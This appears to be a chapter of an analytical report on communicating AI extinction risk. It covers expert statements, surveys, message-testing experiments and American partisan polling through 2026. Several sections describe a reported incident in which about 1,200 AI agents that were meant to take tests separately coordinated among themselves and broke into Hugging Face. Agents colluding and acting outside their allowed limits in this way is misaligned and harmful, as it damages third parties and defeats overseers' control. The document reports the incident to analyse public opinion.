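In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). The climate scientist Alan Robock and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. The center, a nonprofit, checked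 signatories' identities by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

The 2023 extinction statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, so people can sign it for very different reasons. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might sign because 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared research on those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

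In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a much stronger statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, as a signatory.

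Few of those 50,000 people can be AI experts, so the total is weak evidence of expert opinion. The signatories want AI development to stop until scientists agree that it is safe, so disagreement among experts helps their case. Climate campaigners, by contrast, argue that governments should act because scientists agree about the danger.

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by AI company employees, asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It said that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities then growing faster than people can understand or control. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives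 were among those who signed.

The signatories' personal comments show how much their views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which survival depends on coordination. Laura Weidinger of Google began hers with a condition, "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". OpenAI itself said that the world may need to pace AI at some point, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

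### The September calls for a slowdown

Amodei went further on 12 September, saying "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to take cybersecurity tests separately had instead coordinated over a makeshift message board and broken into the company's systems. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People can check this claim within a year or so, unlike a warning of extinction.

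He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and speed, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He stressed that none of this means halting model training.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman agreed on pacing and promised evaluators the same access, but did not want to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors and warned against letting a handful of organizations control AI. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that Hassabis thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier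 Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sensibly counts neither Altman's nor Musk's reply as a full endorsement. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

People who warn about AI also disagree about how much its development needs to slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued that the right choices could make the risks very small. The next day, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible because making the risk very small would take many years.

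### What Hinton, Bengio and the company scientists claimed

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper dated 28 September, is the most detailed of these warnings. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

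They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They claim that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could set off an intelligence explosion.

Part of that evidence is an estimate of *r*, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds to the research workforce, which speeds up progress, but discoveries get harder to make. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added research effort and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months.

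Progress could slow because experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a large model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say they lack direct evidence on slow processes such as training. They mention human extinction as the most extreme possible outcome of a loss of control.

Their recommendations are also conditional. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research institute GovAI, lists a speed limit on capabilities among the options governments should develop, along with international agreements to pace progress "if needed." A news report that the 22 experts want to stop AI, or that they expect it to kill everyone, would be wrong.

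### Priority and probability

Surveys are more comparable to the 97% figure, because researchers decide whom to ask and can count the people who disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The group columns give average ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

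| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
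| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The shares of experts who agreed with the first two statements add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both, assuming they all answered both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that others exaggerate a risk and still want researchers to work on it.

The 77% figure is uncertain, though. Field emailed 1,090 people and only about 10% replied, and those who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. If half of those who didn't reply would have agreed, the figure for everyone emailed would be about 53%. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded the survey, but they were only 9% of the sample. Even if all of them agreed, about 75% of the other participants must have agreed.

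Experts disagree much more about how likely a catastrophe is. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it near zero. He also cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. That survey predates the events of 2026, and Field warns that even results from a few years ago may be out of date.

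Some experts' public warnings have become more urgent. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, afterwards said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Readers might take "meaningful" to mean probabilities as different as 2% and 40%.

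### Do skeptical experts just need more information?

Field found that experts fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see future AI as an agent that may resist control. Experts in the first cluster tended to know less about AI safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

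This is the information deficit model again, applied to experts. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Field tested the idea by randomly assigning participants to read one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews.

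The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Asking the same questions before and after makes small effects easier to detect, but the experiment would still have missed an effect as small as those of most climate messages. The result shows only that a short text didn't greatly change experts' opinions.

### What a communicator could say

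The evidence would support any of these sentences:

1. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives have said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority.
2. Of 111 AI experts who answered a 2025 survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were overstated.
3. In a large survey of AI researchers, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI above 10%.

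The AI Impacts survey does not support the claim that "most AI experts believe that AI will probably cause human extinction." Most of the researchers surveyed put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or lower, and "probably" means more than 50%.

Campaigners will be tempted to drop the second half of sentence 2. If they do, opponents could quote the 43% from the same survey, and the campaign would look dishonest and less persuasive.

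Under the gateway belief model, the accurate sentences could also lower concern. Someone who thinks 90% of AI experts want researchers to be concerned would lower their estimate after hearing 77%, while someone who thinks 60% do would raise it. Sentence 3 might reassure people who assumed that most experts expect a catastrophe.

Researchers could test this by repeating the climate consensus experiments with these figures. Field's experiment is not a substitute, because his participants were experts and they read arguments instead of counts of what other experts think. If AI resembles climate, the figures will change people's estimates of expert opinion much more than their support for any policy.

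### Warnings from the companies that build AI

Oil and coal companies supported the American campaign to spread doubt about climate science, whereas some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the AI industry itself. Critics ask what the industry gains from them. Telling people that a product might end humanity also tells them how powerful it is, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline about the extinction statement whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

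The critics had more evidence to cite by 2026. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. The investor David Sacks also questioned Amodei's motives. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

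But Karpf doesn't dismiss the danger, and his argument shows that someone can believe the companies' warnings and still reject their plans. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He says readers should take Amodei "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power."

Their defenders can reply that a warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests, as with the Republicans who corrected false climate claims in Benegal and Scruggs's experiment.

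Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is as dangerous as Amodei says. If she believes that warnings drive away customers and investors, she might expect him to give one with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. If she believes that warnings attract investors, she might replace the 0.1 with 0.5. Bayes' rule gives these results:

Warnings are costly: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86

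Warnings are good for business: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55

The same essay can persuade one reader and barely affect another, depending on what they think it costs him.

Coxon gave up his job, but Amodei was less clearly acting against his own interest when he proposed coordinated pacing. He wrote that it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," and limiting everyone's pace could protect whoever is ahead. A company that slows down alone sacrifices more. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei claims in his second essay that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders would need figures to judge that.

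The charge of hype fits university researchers less well, because most of them have no model to sell. Hinton and Bengio have given many of the same warnings as the company heads, so commercial motives can't explain all of the alarm. But they have usually signed the same documents as company executives, so critics can easily treat them all as one group. An experiment could attribute the same warning to a professor, a chief executive or an employee who has just resigned, and measure whom people believe.

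## Tests of AI risk messages: extinction against everyday harms

The best-known expert warnings about AI are about extinction or loss of control, but a campaign could warn about lost jobs or chatbots that harm children. People who want stricter rules for AI disagree about which to emphasize. Some think extinction sounds too much like science fiction to move anyone, and others think it draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

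### Ranking 18 messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) directly compared messages about extinction with messages about everyday harms. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

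Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A theme's score could depend heavily on a single message. The mental health theme scored lower because of one message, in which the speaker described AI as a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. People picked the other two mental health messages as strongest about as often as weakest. Better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than a message's style.

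They conclude that messages about jobs and children have the highest potential to mobilize people. But they measured people's guesses about which message would move them more, and had no control group. Suppose 4% of people would sign a petition after a message about extinction and 6% after one about jobs. The survey would rank jobs above extinction whether 1% would have signed without a message, in which case both messages work, or 10%, in which case both put people off.

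Such guesses can also be wrong, as forecasts about tree planting in the climate tournament were.

Focus groups gave another reason to doubt messages about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about employment, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore worry people but lead them to retrain rather than protest.

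### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak result on existential risk:

- **People avoid thinking about their own death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they play down or reject the message.
- **People underestimate exponential growth.** A story in which AI rapidly improves itself therefore feels unrealistic.
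- **People engage more with information that relates to their own lives.** Nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these explanations applies to messages about AI. The lack of personal experience fits their results best, since jobs and children are familiar subjects. Avoidance of death fits less well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet they scored higher than messages about existential risk. Focus group participants also kept bringing up two teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots. If reminders of death put people off, they should have avoided these stories too, unless people avoid only reminders of their own death.

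### Who ran the test, and whom they want to reach

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They worry about existential risk, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But the result supports the campaign they propose, in which anger about everyday harms would lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability that also protect against catastrophe. They accept that this campaign might achieve only minor measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

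To find an audience, they used a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. A statistical analysis of the answers to 15 questions sorted respondents into 20 segments, and they recommend two in particular. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, protest more often than average and fear for their own jobs. The "World Guardians" are somewhat older, more affluent and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

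The June survey shows who is already concerned and politically active, but not which messages would move them, because the ranking of messages came from the October survey. World Guardians also worry about climate change more than average, so a campaign built around them might help make AI a left-wing issue.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American.

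Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about existential threats, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the effect on those ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the study's many hypotheses, and a value below 0.05 normally counts as statistically significant.

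| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
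| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates is negative. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the third experiment, which was larger, did not replicate it. The figures from that experiment imply that the headlines probably reduced the perceived likelihood or importance of immediate harms by no more than about 0.2 points out of 10, if at all.

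Participants thought AI was less likely to cause existential harms than immediate ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This may help explain why existential risk came so low in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, since people seem to doubt the likelihood of an AI catastrophe more than its severity.

The distraction claim can also be about institutions, because a person can worry about two things at once but parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open questions about funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not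 automatically make people less alert to present problems.

One version of the institutional argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. The release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction, and more investment would not necessarily reduce attention to present harms. Testing the argument would require records of spending and legislation rather than a survey.

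### A "Doomsday" reading packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They randomly assigned 815 Americans to one of five reading packets between January and May 2026. Four packets explained AI neutrally, with or without language such as "how they think," and the choice of language made little difference. The fifth, labeled "Doomsday," contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. One excerpt compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

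The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect versus no effect, favored an effect by about 147,000 to 1 for AI's impact on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. They favored little or no change in how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers for harm, or in whether people expected AI to replace human workers. The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the subject closest to existential risk.

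The result on safety testing is less certain than it looks because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got the same set first. If the second set tended to draw more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if nobody changed their mind. The researchers could have solved this problem by comparing readers of the Doomsday packet with readers of the neutral packets, who answered the same questions, but they only compared the Doomsday readers' answers before and after. The question about AI's effect on society avoids this problem because it was the same both times.

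### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at Soares's own book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

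Before and after, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because the median only moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

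The audience was also unusual. The Harvard audience started at 50%, while AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% on a similar question that did not assume unimpeded development. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The event can show how people respond to hearing that AI may kill everyone when they have chosen to attend a talk about it, which most Americans would not do.

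Only about half of the roughly 180 people who attended answered both surveys. If nobody else changed their estimate, the average rise across the whole audience was about three points, not six. Forty people took only the first survey, and those who found the event unconvincing may have been less willing to answer again.

Without a control group, the study can't show how much answers would have changed anyway. But little else happened to the audience in that hour, so the event probably caused most of the change. Some people may have given the answer Soares had just argued for without changing their minds, though the survey was anonymous. Nobody checked whether people still held their new views the next week.

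Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people. Respondents also reported their familiarity only after the event, when a surprising argument might have made them feel they had known little beforehand. Still, the pattern is plausible, since people who have heard an argument many times have less to learn from hearing it again.

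### Energy use, and a messenger who hardly mattered

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a better-controlled experiment about a more ordinary harm. The experiment randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text saying that AI helps the environment, a text saying that its energy use harms the environment, or no text. The texts came from either a scientist or a journalist.

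On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text made readers' views of AI's environmental impact 29 points more negative, but it raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only five points. Climate messages also change beliefs more than policy support. Readers' stated intention to use AI in future fell by nine points, and they became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity.

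Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message affected only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. Other messengers may still matter for AI. Neither of these two represented a party, so the experiment can't show what effect a Republican or Democratic politician would have.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

Every experiment described so far took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Extinction's last place in the October ranking may be the result most likely to have changed, because campaigners can now point to AI agents that acted outside their limits. The low likelihood that people assigned to existential harms in 2024 may be out of date for the same reason.

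The best evidence of a change comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious. In July and August, Engagious presented scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they reacted to each part of a message. Engagious does not name a sponsor or say how many people took part.

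The July script told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the August script, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering.

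The August script also differed in acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction and in replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing. Since Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, it can't tell how much of the improvement came from mentioning the break-in. But the result fits the idea that people reject extinction messages partly because they can't picture how AI would get out of control. Few participants knew about the break-in, which suggests that news of it had not yet changed many minds by itself.

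In July, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A campaign for these policies may therefore not need to persuade people that extinction is likely. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules, such as a "kill switch" for AI, than "more regulation" in general.

### Tests by campaigners and parties

Other message tests from 2026 came from groups with a stake in AI policy. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes a federal ban on state AI laws. Respondents read quotations without being told who wrote them. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment" won 60% agreement. The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation won 32% agreement,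 while 31% disagreed.

They also asked when AI companies should face major fines. Support for fines was 70% if a company's AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. A ranking like Trippenbach and colleagues' would force people to choose between these two concerns, even if they care about both almost equally.

Toscano and Stone also randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that what people say about changing their vote is weak evidence of what they will do.

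The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 Americans in March. The technology policy think tank ITIF reports in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the firm also tested a political advertisement claiming that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says this figure has no credible basis, and that the test measured how well the advertisement moved voters toward Democrats. An advertisement can do well in such a test while making AI a more partisan issue, because Republicans who see it also learn that the warning comes from Democrats.

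Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* describes a February test by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. The test compared pro-safety and pro-innovation statements among 1,004 likely voters, who favored the pro-safety statements by a factor of five to seven on every question. Safe to Say sells advice on AI messaging and tests its own messages on simulated audiences.

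The Future of Life Institute and Engagious both tested pro-AI arguments that they did not have to defend. Engagious found many weak arguments in its techno-optimist script, but an industry campaign would choose its strongest arguments. These tests are therefore weak evidence of how a warning would do against a well-funded reply.

### Does alarm about AI lead to action?

Most of this research measures concern. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which message would make them act, and Brodeur and colleagues asked what people intended to do. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about signing a petition and about feelings toward AI, but the main text of their article doesn't report the results. Safe to Say cites a British trial by Social Change Lab, with 3,467 people in March 2026, that measured willingness to act rather than action itself. Safe to Say summarizes the main finding as "salience ≠ mobilization",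 meaning that making people notice an issue is different from making them act on it.

There is a little evidence on efficacy. Readers of the Doomsday packet lost confidence in safety testing, one of the main remedies campaigners propose. Some liberals in Engagious's groups doubted that companies would obey new rules or that the government could enforce them. But *UK Compass*, a British report that dial-tested five policy messages, found that the strongest ones said who was responsible and what should be done.

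The evidence on anxiety and fatalism is weaker still. In Seismic's five-country survey, 57% of students said the future felt daunting, and respondents tended to see AI as something that happens to them. But the students may have had other worries in mind, such as rent or war, and the survey did not test whether warnings about AI had made them feel this way. None of the results above shows whether reading about extinction leaves people hopeless.

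Everyday harms and extinction also differ in what a worried person can do alone. A parent can take away a child's phone, and a worker can learn a new skill, but neither response puts pressure on politicians. Nobody can personally avoid extinction, so someone who believes the warning can only support collective action or give up. The theme people rank highest could therefore produce less political action than one that fewer people find convincing.

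An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to a message about extinction, a message about jobs or no message, with or without a specific political step to take. Researchers would then offer everyone a real petition, count the signatures and ask about hopelessness a month later. If 5% of the control group signed and a message raised that to 7%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 2,200 people in each of the six groups. The total of about 13,000 is slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments.

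## American opinion on AI by party, 2021 to early September 2026

Repeated polls are needed to show whether Republicans and Democrats are moving apart on AI, since an experiment can show only how they react to one message. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Republicans were more concerned at first, but Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that the two parties were equally concerned by June 2025.

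| More concerned than excited | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | about 46% | 37% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | 52% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | 50% |

The 2023 Republican figure is calculated from the nine-point fall that Anderson and Bishop report. The 2021 figure is rougher and is based on the gap of about 15 points in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*.

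Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about AI in 2025. Republicans had been more concerned earlier, but Democratic concern rose 20 points in four years, while Republican concern fell nine points in two. The national figure hardly moved after 2023 and stood at 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The national average can stay flat while the parties move in opposite directions, as happened with climate.

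Democratic concern rose 15 of its 20 points by 2023, when Joe Biden was president and ChatGPT had just put AI in the news, so dislike of Donald Trump can't explain most of the rise. The Republican fall is easier to connect with Trump, who returned to office in January 2025 and promotes AI, but two polls taken two years apart don't show when the fall happened. Age may also have contributed. Between 2023 and 2025, concern rose from 42% to 47% among adults under 30, who lean Democratic, and fell from 59% to 52% among those aged 50 to 64.

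A survey that asked about risk instead of concern found the same near-tie in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, by Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports a national survey of 2,519 people. In it, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans gave AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to society. The parties also nearly agreed on benefits. The report's table shows that 76% of each party considered AI at least somewhat beneficial for society, although the summary gives 84% for Republicans, which would put them ten points ahead of Democrats.

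### Trust in regulators switched sides

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about who can be trusted to control AI. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Democrats had become the more skeptical party, at 74% compared with 61% of Republicans (Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026)).

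Trump replaced Biden between those two polls, so Republicans who distrusted Biden's officials could trust Trump's without changing their minds about AI. Republicans were already the more trusting party when Pew asked a differently worded question in March 2025, two months after the inauguration. In that poll, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

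Opinion of AI companies has also split by party, even though presidents don't run them. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats doubted that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats did.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, shows a similar change. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also had growing gaps in the same direction. Anthropic, which entered the ranking only in 2026, had a gap of one point. Earlier that year, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The dispute may have hurt Anthropic's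 reputation among Republicans or improved it among Democrats, but without an earlier score it's impossible to tell.

The Washington Times overstates the split when it writes that Democrats have almost no favorable view of AI companies. The gap between the two parties' scores doesn't show that the Democrats' score is near zero. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

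A company's good standing with a party's members also doesn't guarantee that they will listen to its chief executive. Republicans rate OpenAI more highly than Democrats do, but conservatives in Engagious's July focus groups were unmoved by a script that cited Sam Altman's warnings.

### Is a 22-point gap polarization?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed adults about AI twice in 2026, reaching 1,330 in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times. The table uses figures from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

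| | Democrats, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, spring | Republicans, summer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% |
| It has done about the right amount | 13% | 12% | 38% | 31% |
| It has done too much | 9% | 8% | 7% | 9% |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% |

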